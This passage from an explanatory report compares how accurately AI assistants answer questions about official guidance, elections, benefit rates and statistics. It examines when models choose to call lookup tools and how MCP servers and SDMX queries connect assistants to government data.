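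Part of that gap arises because a list of options gives hints and lets a model eliminate the bad ones. The free-form marking was also all or nothing, so one mistaken addition could fail an otherwise correct answer. But Harris and colleagues found that such additions were a real problem, as the models often included recommendations that were not in the official guidance. Grok's claim that the Hawaii tsunami warning had been cancelled was similarly unsupported, and its consequences could have been worse.

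Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.84 on CitizenQuery-UK, the ODI's test, where it also marked the answers, including its own. It scored only 19% on free-form answers about public health in a separate test. The subjects and scoring rules differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is a good reason not to read 0.84 as "84% correct".

These models dated from early 2025 or earlier and also answered from memory. They did better on guidance for the general public, where o1 scored 86%, than on guidance for clinicians. That is somewhat reassuring, since the public is probably the group most likely to act on a chatbot's answer without checking it.

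### Answers from official text

GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant, answers only from guidance published on GOV.UK. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked it about 26,000 questions in two pilots. Its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90% in the latest, because of the team's work and better underlying models. The current version uses Anthropic's Claude.

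This measure is stricter than the ODI's. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content, and many of the answers that fail address only part of the question. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often GOV.UK Chat states something false, but it shows that restricting a model to official text does not prevent omissions.

GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, now that it can ask users to clarify ambiguous ones. If the 90% accuracy rate applies only to the questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 questions within its scope get a fully accurate reply. The service says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but it was assessing its own product and published no figures for the other assistants.

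The chatbot is now available to the public in the GOV.UK app. The Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) describes the chatbot as experimental. The US government opened a similar service, America.gov, in September 2026. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). With that many sources, an assistant has more chances to merge two programmes with similar names, as the Northmoor summary did with two grants.

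Official information can also be out of date by the time it reaches the user. Cal Fire, California's forestry and fire protection department, has a chatbot that answers from its own websites. Reporters from the news organisation CalMatters asked it whether the Ranch Fire, which had burned 4,293 acres in San Bernardino County, was contained. It said the fire was 50% contained as of the "latest" update, from 10 June. That figure was six days old, and containment had since reached 85%, according to LAist's *Cal Fire rolled out an AI chatbot*. The error made the fire sound worse than it was, but in the first days of a growing fire, a report that old could make the fire sound less serious than it is.

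The chatbot couldn't provide information about evacuation orders. When asked who issues them, it sometimes answered correctly that law enforcement does and sometimes said it didn't know. Issac Sanchez, a Cal Fire spokesman, agreed that people could reasonably expect it to answer questions about evacuations. If a fire had no orders, he said, the chatbot should say that there don't appear to be any. That would be safe only if the chatbot had a complete and current list of orders. Otherwise, it could give the same answer about a fire that did have orders.

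Small changes in wording also affected the chatbot's answers. It listed items only when asked "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" When the reporters asked about a "go bag" or a "fire preparedness kit", it said that it wasn't sure or sent them to a Cal Fire website, which had the list. CalMatters found no incorrect answers apart from the outdated ones, so a test that counted only false statements would have missed most of the service's problems.

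### Answers with web search

Newer tests have used assistants that can search the web, mostly with questions about US elections. Voting rules suit these tests because they differ between states, change often and include strict deadlines. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six current models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, after compiling the correct answers from official sources (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026).

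Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete. About 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated information in 20% of its English answers, and Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

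De la Fuente and colleagues count only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of the total, as potentially misleading voters in a meaningful way. That figure looks too low because it excludes incomplete answers, which they define as omitting a required step in a way that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Such an omission can be just as bad for the voter as a wrong date, and incomplete answers were more common than either outdated or inaccurate ones.

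The researchers asked each question only once, chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps. The results probably overstate the error rate for an average voter in an average state.

In October 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran a separate test of seven chatbots, including Google's AI search products, for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. It found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% could have misled a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report. Claude gave one set of Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.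 In both tests, accuracy varied widely between chatbots, and ChatGPT made fewer errors than Claude.

A third group, States United, found no factual errors in 402 answers that researchers collected from ChatGPT and Google in January and February 2026 (*AI and Elections*, 2026). In a first round the previous autumn, 7% to 8% of answers had contained errors. The improvement is probably real, but the two rounds used different sets of questions, and at least 79 of the later answers were only lists of links, with no sentences that could be wrong. ChatGPT also left out at least one declared candidate in 89% of its answers about who was running for governor.

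So error rates from zero to 29% can all be fair descriptions of recent assistants, and much of the difference comes from whether the tester counts omissions. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, an early test that included Meta's Llama 2, most testers judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Models have improved since then, and outright falsehoods have become less common, but missing conditions have been harder to eliminate.

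### What free text does well

Official pages have to serve everyone, so they include many conditions that don't apply to a given reader. Majithia and colleagues give the example of a page with one rule for people under 18 and another for those who are not British citizens. Readers have to work out which sentences matter, but an assistant that knows the user's circumstances can do that for them. A Northmoor tenant whose rent includes heating needs one sentence explaining that this grant is not available to them and another about where else to look, rather than all eight fields of a notice.

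People with access to the official text can also fail to find the right answer. Harris and colleagues gave their multiple-choice questions to five people who were not public health specialists, who could use search engines and had about two minutes per question. The group scored 88%, below the best models' 92% to 93%. A patient reader with more time would do better, but many people looking up a rule on a phone are in a hurry.

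Users of GOV.UK Chat said it saved them time and helped them decide what to do next, sometimes without phoning a call centre. In a follow-up survey, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied. These figures are encouraging but imprecise, because they appear to come from only 45 responses.

Replacing the prose with links can also make the official source harder to identify. During States United's test, Google began answering many election questions with a list of links and no explanation. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the answers didn't show voters which link was the official site or where to start. The earlier summaries had mentioned an official state election site 56% of the time.

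One of the most attractive arguments for free text is that an assistant can explain an English page in Spanish within seconds, but the recent evidence is least reassuring on this use. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked their election questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, and all six models did worse. The answers often got the core fact right but left out the exceptions and details that a voter needs. Someone who can't easily read the English page is more likely to depend on the summary and less able to check it.

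In a summary of its benchmark, the ODI concludes that "no advice is better than bad advice" for questions like these. That is too strong as a general rule, because someone who never learns that the heating grant exists misses out on £240, just as someone who applies after the deadline does. The conclusion is more convincing for a specific date or amount, where the official page has the answer and following a link takes very little effort.

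### Missing data or rewording

The right remedy for each error in the Northmoor summary depends on its cause. If the model never received the current notice, the developer has to supply better data. If the model received the notice but wrote something else, better data won't help much, and the assistant would do better to show the field itself.

| Error | More likely cause | Does giving the model the current record help? |
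|---|---|---|
| Old version used | Missing data | Yes, if the old version is removed |
| Unsupported claim added | Either | Partly; a model can still add to a correct record |
| Two records merged | Either | Not always; both records may be current |
| Value changed | Either | Only if the model had a wrong or old value |
| Condition dropped | Either | Partly; the model can still leave it out |
| Key fact buried | Rewording | No |

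A researcher could separate the two causes by asking the same model the same questions with and without the official record. Errors that disappear when the model has the record come from missing data, and those that remain come mostly from how the model uses it. Fadurudeen's weather replay came close to this test, and the false reassurance disappeared once the model had the alerts. Similarly, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a fact-checking study in which good evidence improved results more than smarter models did.

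None of the tests on public guidance made this comparison. CitizenQuery-UK and *Healthy LLMs?* withheld the official text from every model, while GOV.UK Chat always searches it. Missing data can't explain all of the 10% of GOV.UK Chat answers that were inaccurate, since the guidance is there to search. Some may be due to a search that failed to find the right passage, as with Cal Fire's "go bag", but the published results don't separate these from cases where the model had the passage and left something out.

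## How models decide whether to consult a tool

GOV.UK Chat searches official guidance for every question. General-purpose assistants usually let the model choose whether to look something up or answer from memory, and an accurate feed doesn't help users if the model doesn't consult it. Several studies from 2026 show that models often choose badly. Most of this research is about avoiding unnecessary lookups, though, and doesn't settle what an assistant should do about official facts that change.

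### From question to tool call

Suppose that Northmoor Council makes a weekly payment to people who care for a disabled relative, and that an assistant has a tool for looking up the current rate. Two guides for developers, OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, describe nearly the same sequence:

1. The developer's software sends the model the user's question and a description of each tool, including its name, what it does and what inputs it takes.
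2. The model writes either an answer or a tool call. Here the call would name the tool, `get_benefit_rate`, and give "carer's payment" as the input.
3. Software outside the model runs the call and gets a result, such as £84 a week.
4. The software sends the conversation back to the model with the result added.
5. The model writes an answer that draws on the result, or makes another call.

The model makes the choice in step 2 the same way it writes everything else, by predicting the next piece of text. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied models that start each tool call with a special marker. If such a model always picks the most probable next piece, it calls the tool whenever the marker is more probable than any ordinary word.

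The tool descriptions and instructions in a model's input affect whether it calls a tool. OpenAI advises developers to state when to use each tool and when not to, and to offer fewer than about 20 tools at the start. Anthropic says that Claude, by default, calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer isn't already in the conversation, and answers directly when it can rely on stable knowledge. An instruction such as "Always call a tool first before responding" makes calls more likely.

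Developers can also take the choice away from the model. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a setting that forces the model to call one named tool. Anthropic recommends this setting when the model might otherwise answer without the tool.

### Need, utility and affordability

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision into need, utility and affordability. A model needs a tool if its answer without the tool falls below an acceptable standard. The utility of a call is the score with the tool minus the score without it. If a description of a company scores 0.6 from memory and 0.9 after a web search, the search has a utility of 0.3. If the search turns up a misleading page and the score falls to 0.5, the utility is −0.1. A call is affordable if the gain justifies the cost. If the budget covers only 100 searches, the best policy is to use them on the 100 questions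 with the largest gains.

A tool can improve an answer only as far as the answer falls short without it. An answer that already scores 0.85 out of 1 can gain at most 0.15. Even when an answer has room to improve, the tool may not help, because it may return nothing useful or the model may misuse the result.

The team tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. Each model did every task without the tool, with the tool required, and with the tool optional. In one of the search tasks, the models described 500 entities taken from real chat logs, and another language model judged the factual accuracy of the descriptions. The "ideal" column in this table shows the score each model would have received if it had searched only when searching helped.

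| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model's own choice (share searched) | Ideal choice (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the entities and did no better than if it had never searched. It searched nearly as often as the ideal policy would have, so its main problem was searching for the wrong entities. Mistral never searched and Llama always did, which suggests that neither model's decision to search depended on the question.

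The ideal scores are somewhat inflated because they come from comparing the two answers afterwards and keeping the better one, which no real system can do. Scores also vary by chance, especially for GPT-5.5, whose settings made its answers vary. Picking the higher of two such scores raises the average even if the tool contributes nothing, so some of the gap between 0.86 and 0.94 is probably due to chance.

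When left to choose whether to search, none of the seven models beat a policy of always searching. On this task, at least, searching selectively saved money but did not improve accuracy. Searching improved 44% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers when its answer from memory was weak or middling, but made 32% worse when that answer was already good.

Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict need and utility from a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while reading the question. The need classifier was generally more accurate than the model's own statement about whether it needed help, and using it to allocate a limited number of tool calls improved average scores for all six open models. The utility classifier helped much less, because utility also depends on what the tool will return. This should be less of a problem with an official feed, since a lookup of the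 carer's payment should return either the current rate or an error, while the five pages a web search will find are hard to predict.

### The gap between needing a tool and calling it

Two other studies used probes to find out why models call tools at the wrong times. A probe is a classifier that predicts one property from a model's hidden states.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark with 18 sets of tasks involving calculation, factual knowledge or step-by-step procedures. The tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible without a tool. The team first had each model attempt every task without tools, and counted a tool call as necessary if the model failed.

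With neutral instructions, the models called tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced the calls, but it also removed useful ones, and accuracy on the hard tasks fell by an average of 11 percentage points across six models. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool could be even worse. Llama 3.1 8B often wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call, and its accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2%.

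The probes, which read the hidden states just before the model began its reply, did much better. They distinguished necessary from unnecessary calls with scores of 0.89 to 0.96, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The team then used the probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, saying either that it needed a tool or could answer directly. This cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

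Cheng and colleagues used a stricter definition, running each question ten times without tools and counting a call as necessary if the model failed even once. They then gave four small models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions. The mismatch figures below are theirs and include both unnecessary and missing calls. The share of necessary calls each model skipped is calculated from their counts.

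| Model | Arithmetic: mismatch | Arithmetic: necessary calls skipped | Factual: mismatch | Factual: necessary calls skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 24% | 31.1% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 70% | 41.8% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 74% | 30.8% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.0% | 75% | 32.8% | 74% |

Skipped tool calls matter most to someone who needs an official fact. Qwen3-4B had the lowest mismatch on arithmetic, but it skipped 70% of the calls it needed. Its mismatch was low because most of the problems were easy and it usually didn't use the calculator.

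To find where the errors arose, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether a tool call was necessary and another to detect whether the model was about to make one. In most errors, the first probe correctly detected whether a call was needed but the model did the opposite, even in many cases where that probe was very confident. At the point where the model chooses its next word, the two signals were almost unrelated. They call this the knowing-doing gap. When they forced the model to follow the first probe, Qwen3-8B's mismatch fell from 42% to 9% on arithmetic and from 30% to 20% on factual questions.

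A probe shows that a trained classifier can extract information from the model's hidden states, but not that the model uses that information, so saying the model "knows" overstates the evidence. The signal was also weaker for factual questions than for arithmetic. A long multiplication looks hard, but a question about an obscure date looks much like one about a famous date. Questions about official facts are more like the factual questions, so the strong arithmetic results are a poor guide to them.

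Most of the models in these studies are small, and current assistants probably skip fewer necessary tool calls. But GPT-5.5's results on the entity task are a reason not to assume that larger models have solved the problem.

### A benefit rate that changed last week

All three studies define a model as needing a tool when it can't answer correctly without one. This works for multiplication, where the right answer never changes, and for When2Tool's factual tasks, which range from the capital of France to invented entities that no training data could contain. A benefit rate is different from both because the training data contains an answer that used to be right.

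Suppose that Northmoor's carer's payment was £81 a week when the model's training data ended nine months ago, and that the council raised it to £84 last Monday. Many pages in the training data gave the old figure, so the model assigns it a probability of 95%. The developer has told the software to look up any answer with a probability below 80%, so this rule doesn't trigger a lookup for the payment.

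| | Sunday, before the change | Tuesday, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Official rate | £81 | £84 |
| Model's answer from memory | £81 | £81 |
| Model's confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Does the model need the tool? | No | Yes |
| Utility of a lookup | 0 | 1 |
| Rule based on confidence | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly |
| Rule based on the kind of question | Looks it up unnecessarily | Looks it up and gets £84 |

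Running the question ten times, as Cheng and colleagues did, would not reveal an outdated answer. The model would output £81 every time, and all ten replies would be correct according to last month's answer key. A probe trained on that key would learn to classify the question as needing no tool.

Even a better probe can't detect whether the council has changed the payment. A model's hidden states depend on its training and the text it is given, and the council's decision changed neither. If the user asks the same question on Sunday and Tuesday, the probe reads the same hidden states both days. At best, it can detect that the payment is the sort of fact that may have changed.

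*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods identify facts that have changed since a model's training cutoff. It used dated records of 1,342 facts, such as who led a government, coached a team or owned a company. Methods based on confidence, consistency or likely correctness had average scores of 0.49 to 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In one common group of outdated answers, 31% came with less uncertainty than a typical correct answer.

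A much simpler method ignored the model and used only how often each fact had changed in the past. It scored 0.709 on facts with at least one earlier change. For a fact that changes on average *r* times a year, it estimates the probability of a change within *t* years as 1 − e^(−*rt*). If the carer's payment changes once a year and the cutoff was nine months ago, that gives 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%. The estimate is practically the same on Sunday and Tuesday, and high enough on both days to justify checking. If a council announces its revision dates in advance, developers can do better by using those dates.

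A probe trained specifically to detect changed facts did best, scoring 0.80 to 0.93. The team then simulated a system that could look up only 20% of the questions:

| How the system chose what to look up | Share of outdated answers found |
|---|---|
| Probe for changed facts | 63% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Model's uncertainty about its first word | 45% |
| Probe for correct answers | 29% |

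Selecting answers by uncertainty found more of the outdated ones than random choice, which would have found about 20%, but it missed more than half. The best probe missed more than a third. Elbadry and colleagues tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they didn't test benefit rates or legal rules. Developers who use a commercial model through its public interface usually can't read its hidden states, which rules out probes, the best method, for many official services.

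Asking the model to look up anything newer than its training data isn't reliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that models can give a cutoff date that is too early while also inventing events from well after their real cutoff. Some models appear to have several partial cutoffs, perhaps from different stages of training.

### Using the kind of question as the trigger

The example suggests that the software could check whether the answer is the kind that changes, rather than estimate how likely the model is to be right. It would then consult a tool for "How much is the carer's payment?" however confident the model is, but not for "Why do councils pay carers?"

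Software can predict fairly well whether the answer to a question will change over time. For *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected 4,757 questions, mostly from real users of a chat assistant, and had linguists label each as stable or changeable. A small classifier trained on these labels scored about 0.91 out of 1 across seven languages, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1 and 0.64 for random guessing. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with the labels (0.17 to 0.35).

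The classifier mislabeled stable facts as changeable twice as often as it mislabeled changeable facts as stable. For official information, the first kind of error is better because it leads to a needless lookup instead of an outdated answer. But some errors of the second kind are worrying. For example, the classifier treated the number of books Stephen King has written as fixed, although he is still writing. A classifier trained on few questions about benefits could make the same mistake with a benefit rate.

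Some assistants already seem to decide partly by whether the answer is likely to change. GPT-4o's decisions to search the web correlated at 0.66 or higher with whether a question's answer was changeable, but at no more than 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty. Anthropic's *Web search tool* says that Claude searches for current prices, rates and statistics, and answers directly on established facts. This rule is close to right for official information, although the model still has to apply it to each question.

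A question can depend on a fact it doesn't mention. A useful answer to "Can I afford to drop a day's work to look after my mum?" needs the current benefit payment and probably an earnings limit too. A developer could reduce the risk of missing a needed lookup by having software check the draft answer as well as the question, and require a lookup for any current official amount or deadline in the draft. Conversely, a question about the payment in 2019 asks for a value that is now fixed, even though the rate can change.

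An assistant may also need to look up the same fact more than once. During the Hawaii tsunami warning, a correct result from 8.00pm would have been out of date after the downgrade at 10.38pm. Anthropic's default, which favours a call if the answer isn't already in the conversation, could lead a model to reuse the earlier result. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) uses the term *temporally blind* for models that overlook the time between messages. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% for agreement with people's preferences on whether to call a tool or answer directly. For alerts, the software should attach a time limit to each result and repeat the call when that limit expires.

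### The costs of always calling

Tool calls add delay and cost, which are good reasons not to make one for every question. Anthropic's *How tool use works* points out that each call adds at least one round trip between the model and other software, which can take longer than giving a simple answer. The tool descriptions and results also add to the text that the developer pays the model to process, and some searches carry a separate fee. These costs are small for one user. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5's searches cost a few dollars for the whole 500-entity task. They would be significant for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users.

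Tools can also make answers worse. Searching worsened nearly a third of GPT-OSS-120B's good answers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally improves accuracy on questions that have an answer, but makes models less likely to abstain on questions that don't. Irrelevant search results make this problem worse. If someone asks for next month's unemployment rate, no official figure exists yet, but a web search could find a bank's forecast, which the model might present as the official figure.

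This objection applies more strongly to searching the web than to reading one field from an official feed, because a feed of published unemployment figures contains no bank forecasts. Wu and colleagues' calculator tests are probably a closer comparison, since a calculator also returns a single unambiguous value. On plain multiplication, the calculator rarely made an answer worse. But the model still has to use the result properly. On word problems with large numbers, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.02 when it used the calculator for 97% of them and 0.14 when the researchers limited it to 20%. An assistant built on a model that weak should show users the official value instead of passing it through the model.

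The overhead also depends on how many questions trigger a lookup. A developer could force a call only for current alerts, rates, deadlines and eligibility rules, and let the model choose everywhere else. In the Northmoor example, this approach would trigger a needless call on Sunday and on every other day until the rate changed. A hand-off rule has to take into account how much harm an error would do, because that determines how many needless calls are worth making to avoid it. For a carer planning a household budget, getting the right figure is worth a short delay.

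## Querying official statistics directly

An assistant that decides to look up a statistic still has to request the right one. An alert feed can return every alert in force at one location, but a statistics agency publishes separate figures for each measure, place and year. If the assistant requests the wrong year or place, it often gets a genuine official figure that doesn't answer the user's question. Connecting assistants to official data therefore prevents most invented numbers, but not mistaken requests.

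### One question through the Model Context Protocol

Suppose a user asks what share of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. The answer is in PLACES, a dataset of local health estimates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An assistant can reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and most large AI companies have since adopted.

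MCP standardises the messages between two pieces of software. The client is part of the assistant's app. The server is a program that offers tools for querying a data source. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, use the dentist question to show where these fit into an ordinary tool call:

1. The model checks the server's list of tools and finds `get_cdc_places_data`, which "fetches data from the CDC PLACES dataset".
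2. The model fills in the tool's parameters, including the year (2018), the measure (`DENTIST`) and the geographic level (county).
3. The client sends these to the server, which turns them into a query that the CDC's own interface accepts.
4. The interface returns the matching record, and the server passes it back to the model, which words an answer.

Ordinary code builds the query and fetches the record the same way every time. Most of the risk is in step 2, because a parameter can be valid but wrong, which produces no error message.

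The year is particularly easy to get wrong. The CDC combines a health survey with census data that arrive about a year later, so most PLACES figures come out two years after the survey. The 2024 release describes 2022. When Mendoza and colleagues asked chatbots for 2022 figures, they typically used the 2022 release, which mostly describes 2020. In Nassau, New York, 5.8% of adults had no health insurance in 2022, compared with 11.7% in 2020. An assistant that made this mistake would give about twice the correct figure, with a correct link to the CDC.

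It's safer for the server to select records by the year they describe, which the records include, than to tell the model to add two years and choose a release itself. The interface's documentation mentions 29 measures in the 2023 release that use 2021 survey data, which implies that other measures use a different year, so adding two years would not work for every measure.

A server can also send the model written guidance, such as a table of valid codes, but models don't always use it. *LLM within MCP Matters* (2026) reports 54,000 trials with 24 models on a server for legal information. Without a search tool, 23 of the models reliably used a reference table in the server's instructions. When a search tool was also present, nine of them used the table less than 15% of the time. With three changes to the instructions combined, 20 models used the table at least 86% of the time, but single changes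 sometimes made a model worse. Checks in the server's own code, such as rejecting an unknown measure, work whether or not the model uses the guidance.

### The US government pilot

Mendoza and colleagues were fellows of the US Digital Corps, a programme run by the General Services Administration (GSA). In July and August 2025 they tested models on PLACES and on USAspending, a much more complex database that covers federal grants, contracts and loans.

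| Round | Models | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 24 July | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 on PLACES and 22 on USAspending, ten times each | Data retrieval: 2.1% correct on PLACES, 0% on USAspending |
| Prompting, 28 July | GPT-4.1 | 6 on each dataset, under seven conditions | Near 100% when the prompt contained the data, very low otherwise |
| MCP, 1 August | Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 new ones on PLACES and 22 on USAspending | 100% on PLACES, 89.5% on the 19 USAspending questions that the server covered |

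The baseline questions covered data retrieval, methodology and interpretation. The models explained methodology well, scoring 93% and 88% on PLACES and 100% on USAspending. But when asked for a PLACES figure, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer in 73% of trials, and Gemini declined to answer in 63%.

In the prompting round, the team gave ChatGPT increasing amounts of help:

| Condition | What the prompt contained |
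|---|---|
| 1 | The question alone |
| 2 | The question and a request for citations |
| 3 | The same, and a request to justify the choice of sources |
| 4 | The question and the name of the dataset |
| 5 | A request to write the query for the agency's interface |
| 6 | The same, with a link to the documentation |
| 7 | The question and the interface's actual response |

Naming the dataset did not help, and only 17% of the queries ChatGPT wrote were valid. When the prompt included the interface's response, ChatGPT answered almost every question correctly. Mendoza and colleagues conclude that models are good at interpreting data but bad at retrieving it. That seems right, although the last condition was an easy test of interpretation because the researchers had already selected the right records and ChatGPT only had to read them.

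For the final round, the team built an MCP server for each dataset and switched to Claude, which they describe as the only model that supported MCP at the time. Without the servers, Claude answered none of the PLACES questions and got 15 of the 22 USAspending questions wrong. With them, it correctly answered all the PLACES questions and 17 of the 19 USAspending questions that the server's tools covered. Of the remaining two, Claude answered one partly correctly and failed the other because part of the USAspending interface was down.

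Some of the report's figures are hard to reconcile. Mendoza and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise from 18% to 95%. The 95% is the average of 100% and 89.5%. The 18% is probably the average of Claude's scores without the servers (0% on PLACES and about 37% on USAspending, assuming the seven questions it didn't get wrong were all among the 19). The 2.1% baseline on PLACES also differs slightly from 2.5%, the average of the separate scores for ChatGPT (5%) and Gemini (0%). Either figure means two or three correct answers in 120 attempts. The final PLACES test used ten trials per question according to the text, but five according to a chart caption.

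The GSA's announcement, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (2026), describes accuracy as improving "by 95%", which confuses the final score with the gain. FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data* compares baseline scores of 0% and 2.1% with the final 95%, but those scores came from different models and partly different questions. The fair comparison is between Claude with the server and Claude without it. On PLACES, the improvement from no answers to all correct is far too large to be due to chance.

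The 89.5% score on USAspending is less impressive than it looks. Seven of the 19 questions were about methodology, which the earlier models had answered perfectly without a server. The score also leaves out three questions that the server's tools didn't cover. Counting those as wrong would lower Claude's score to 77%.

The servers also made Claude less likely to decline to answer, which it did in only 3.4% of trials with a server. On the three questions the servers didn't cover, it sometimes used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer, whereas without a server it had given no answer.

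These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are better at using websites on their own. In one pilot test, an agent that could operate the USAspending site took over 16 minutes on a question, applied the wrong filters and got the wrong answer. The MCP server returned the right one in about a minute. A current agent might well succeed, but a direct query would probably still be faster and cheaper.

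### StatGPT and the SDMX standard

The International Monetary Fund has applied the same idea to economic statistics in its assistant, StatGPT. A language model turns the user's question into a structured query, and an official agency's database returns the figure. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) say in their paper *StatGPT* that this retrieves the exact published figure "every time" because the model never generates a number itself.

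StatGPT's queries follow SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), an international standard for describing and requesting statistics. Each dataset comes with a list of dimensions, such as country, indicator and frequency, and a set of codes for each dimension. A simplified query for Canada's recent economic growth would contain these values:

| Dimension | Value |
|---|---|
| Country | Canada |
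| Indicator | Real GDP growth |
| Frequency | Annual |
| Period | 2018 to 2025 |

The database looks up the figures stored under those codes. If the model invented an indicator code, the query would find no figure, so the mistake would be visible. Because many agencies use the standard, developers can connect one assistant to several of them without designing a new kind of query each time, but they still have to connect each source. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* notes that two UK data services offered SDMX interfaces that StatGPT did not yet use.

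To show why this matters, the IMF team tested ChatGPT. They asked it 25 times for a table of growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026) reports the results:

| How the team asked | Attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
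| In one conversation, with the *Outlook* uploaded | 5 | 14% |

These percentages probably count individual figures, since ten tables each marked right or wrong could not produce a score of 34%. They measure ChatGPT, so they are evidence of the problem but not of how well StatGPT solves it.

Uploading the right publication didn't help, even though ChatGPT did almost perfectly in the GSA pilot when the prompt contained official data. The pilot's prompt contained the response to one query, while the *Outlook* is a long publication with many tables. Five attempts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the contrast suggests that a model needs the specific record, not just a document that contains it.

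The promise of an exact figure "every time" also doesn't guarantee that the query requests the right measure. In *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (2025), Tebrake gives the example of an AI-generated debt figure of 117.1, when the official figures were 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. A structured query would have ruled out 117.1, which matches neither. But if the user wanted net debt and the query requested gross debt, the answer would be about 26 points too high, a bigger error than ChatGPT-style guessing might produce.

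A conference abstract from IAOS (2026) describes a similar system from the company Cantabular. Its model only writes queries, and established statistical software does all the calculations and applies the rules that protect confidential data. This also prevents arithmetic errors by the model, but if the model writes the wrong query, the software still runs it.

### Official servers

Several public bodies now run or publish MCP servers. The US Census Bureau has published one on GitHub, though FedScoop reports that it did not yet cover all the bureau's data. Luke Keller, the bureau's chief innovation officer, called MCP "one of many answers". In January 2026, the US Government Publishing Office announced a server for congressional documents, federal statutes and official notices. The World Bank is adopting MCP for its development data, according to eTrade for all.

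The Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *MCP Servers* describes three free services. One covers more than 1,000 tables on subjects such as population and the economy, with data going back to 1920. The other two cover foreign trade and job vacancies. Users add a web address to their assistant's settings and need no access key. This is much easier than the process Mendoza and colleagues describe, in which a user may have to download a server's code and run it. But few people who ask a chatbot about unemployment will change its settings first, so official servers will probably reach most users only if AI companies connect their assistants to them by default.

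Users may also misunderstand what the data on an official server measures. Latvia's statistical bureau publishes a vacancy server that draws on four job portals and includes salary analysis. If someone asks for the average salary of software developers in Riga, the server would presumably use the pay in job advertisements, which can differ from what developers earn. A good answer would still have to explain what the figure measures, even though the source is official.

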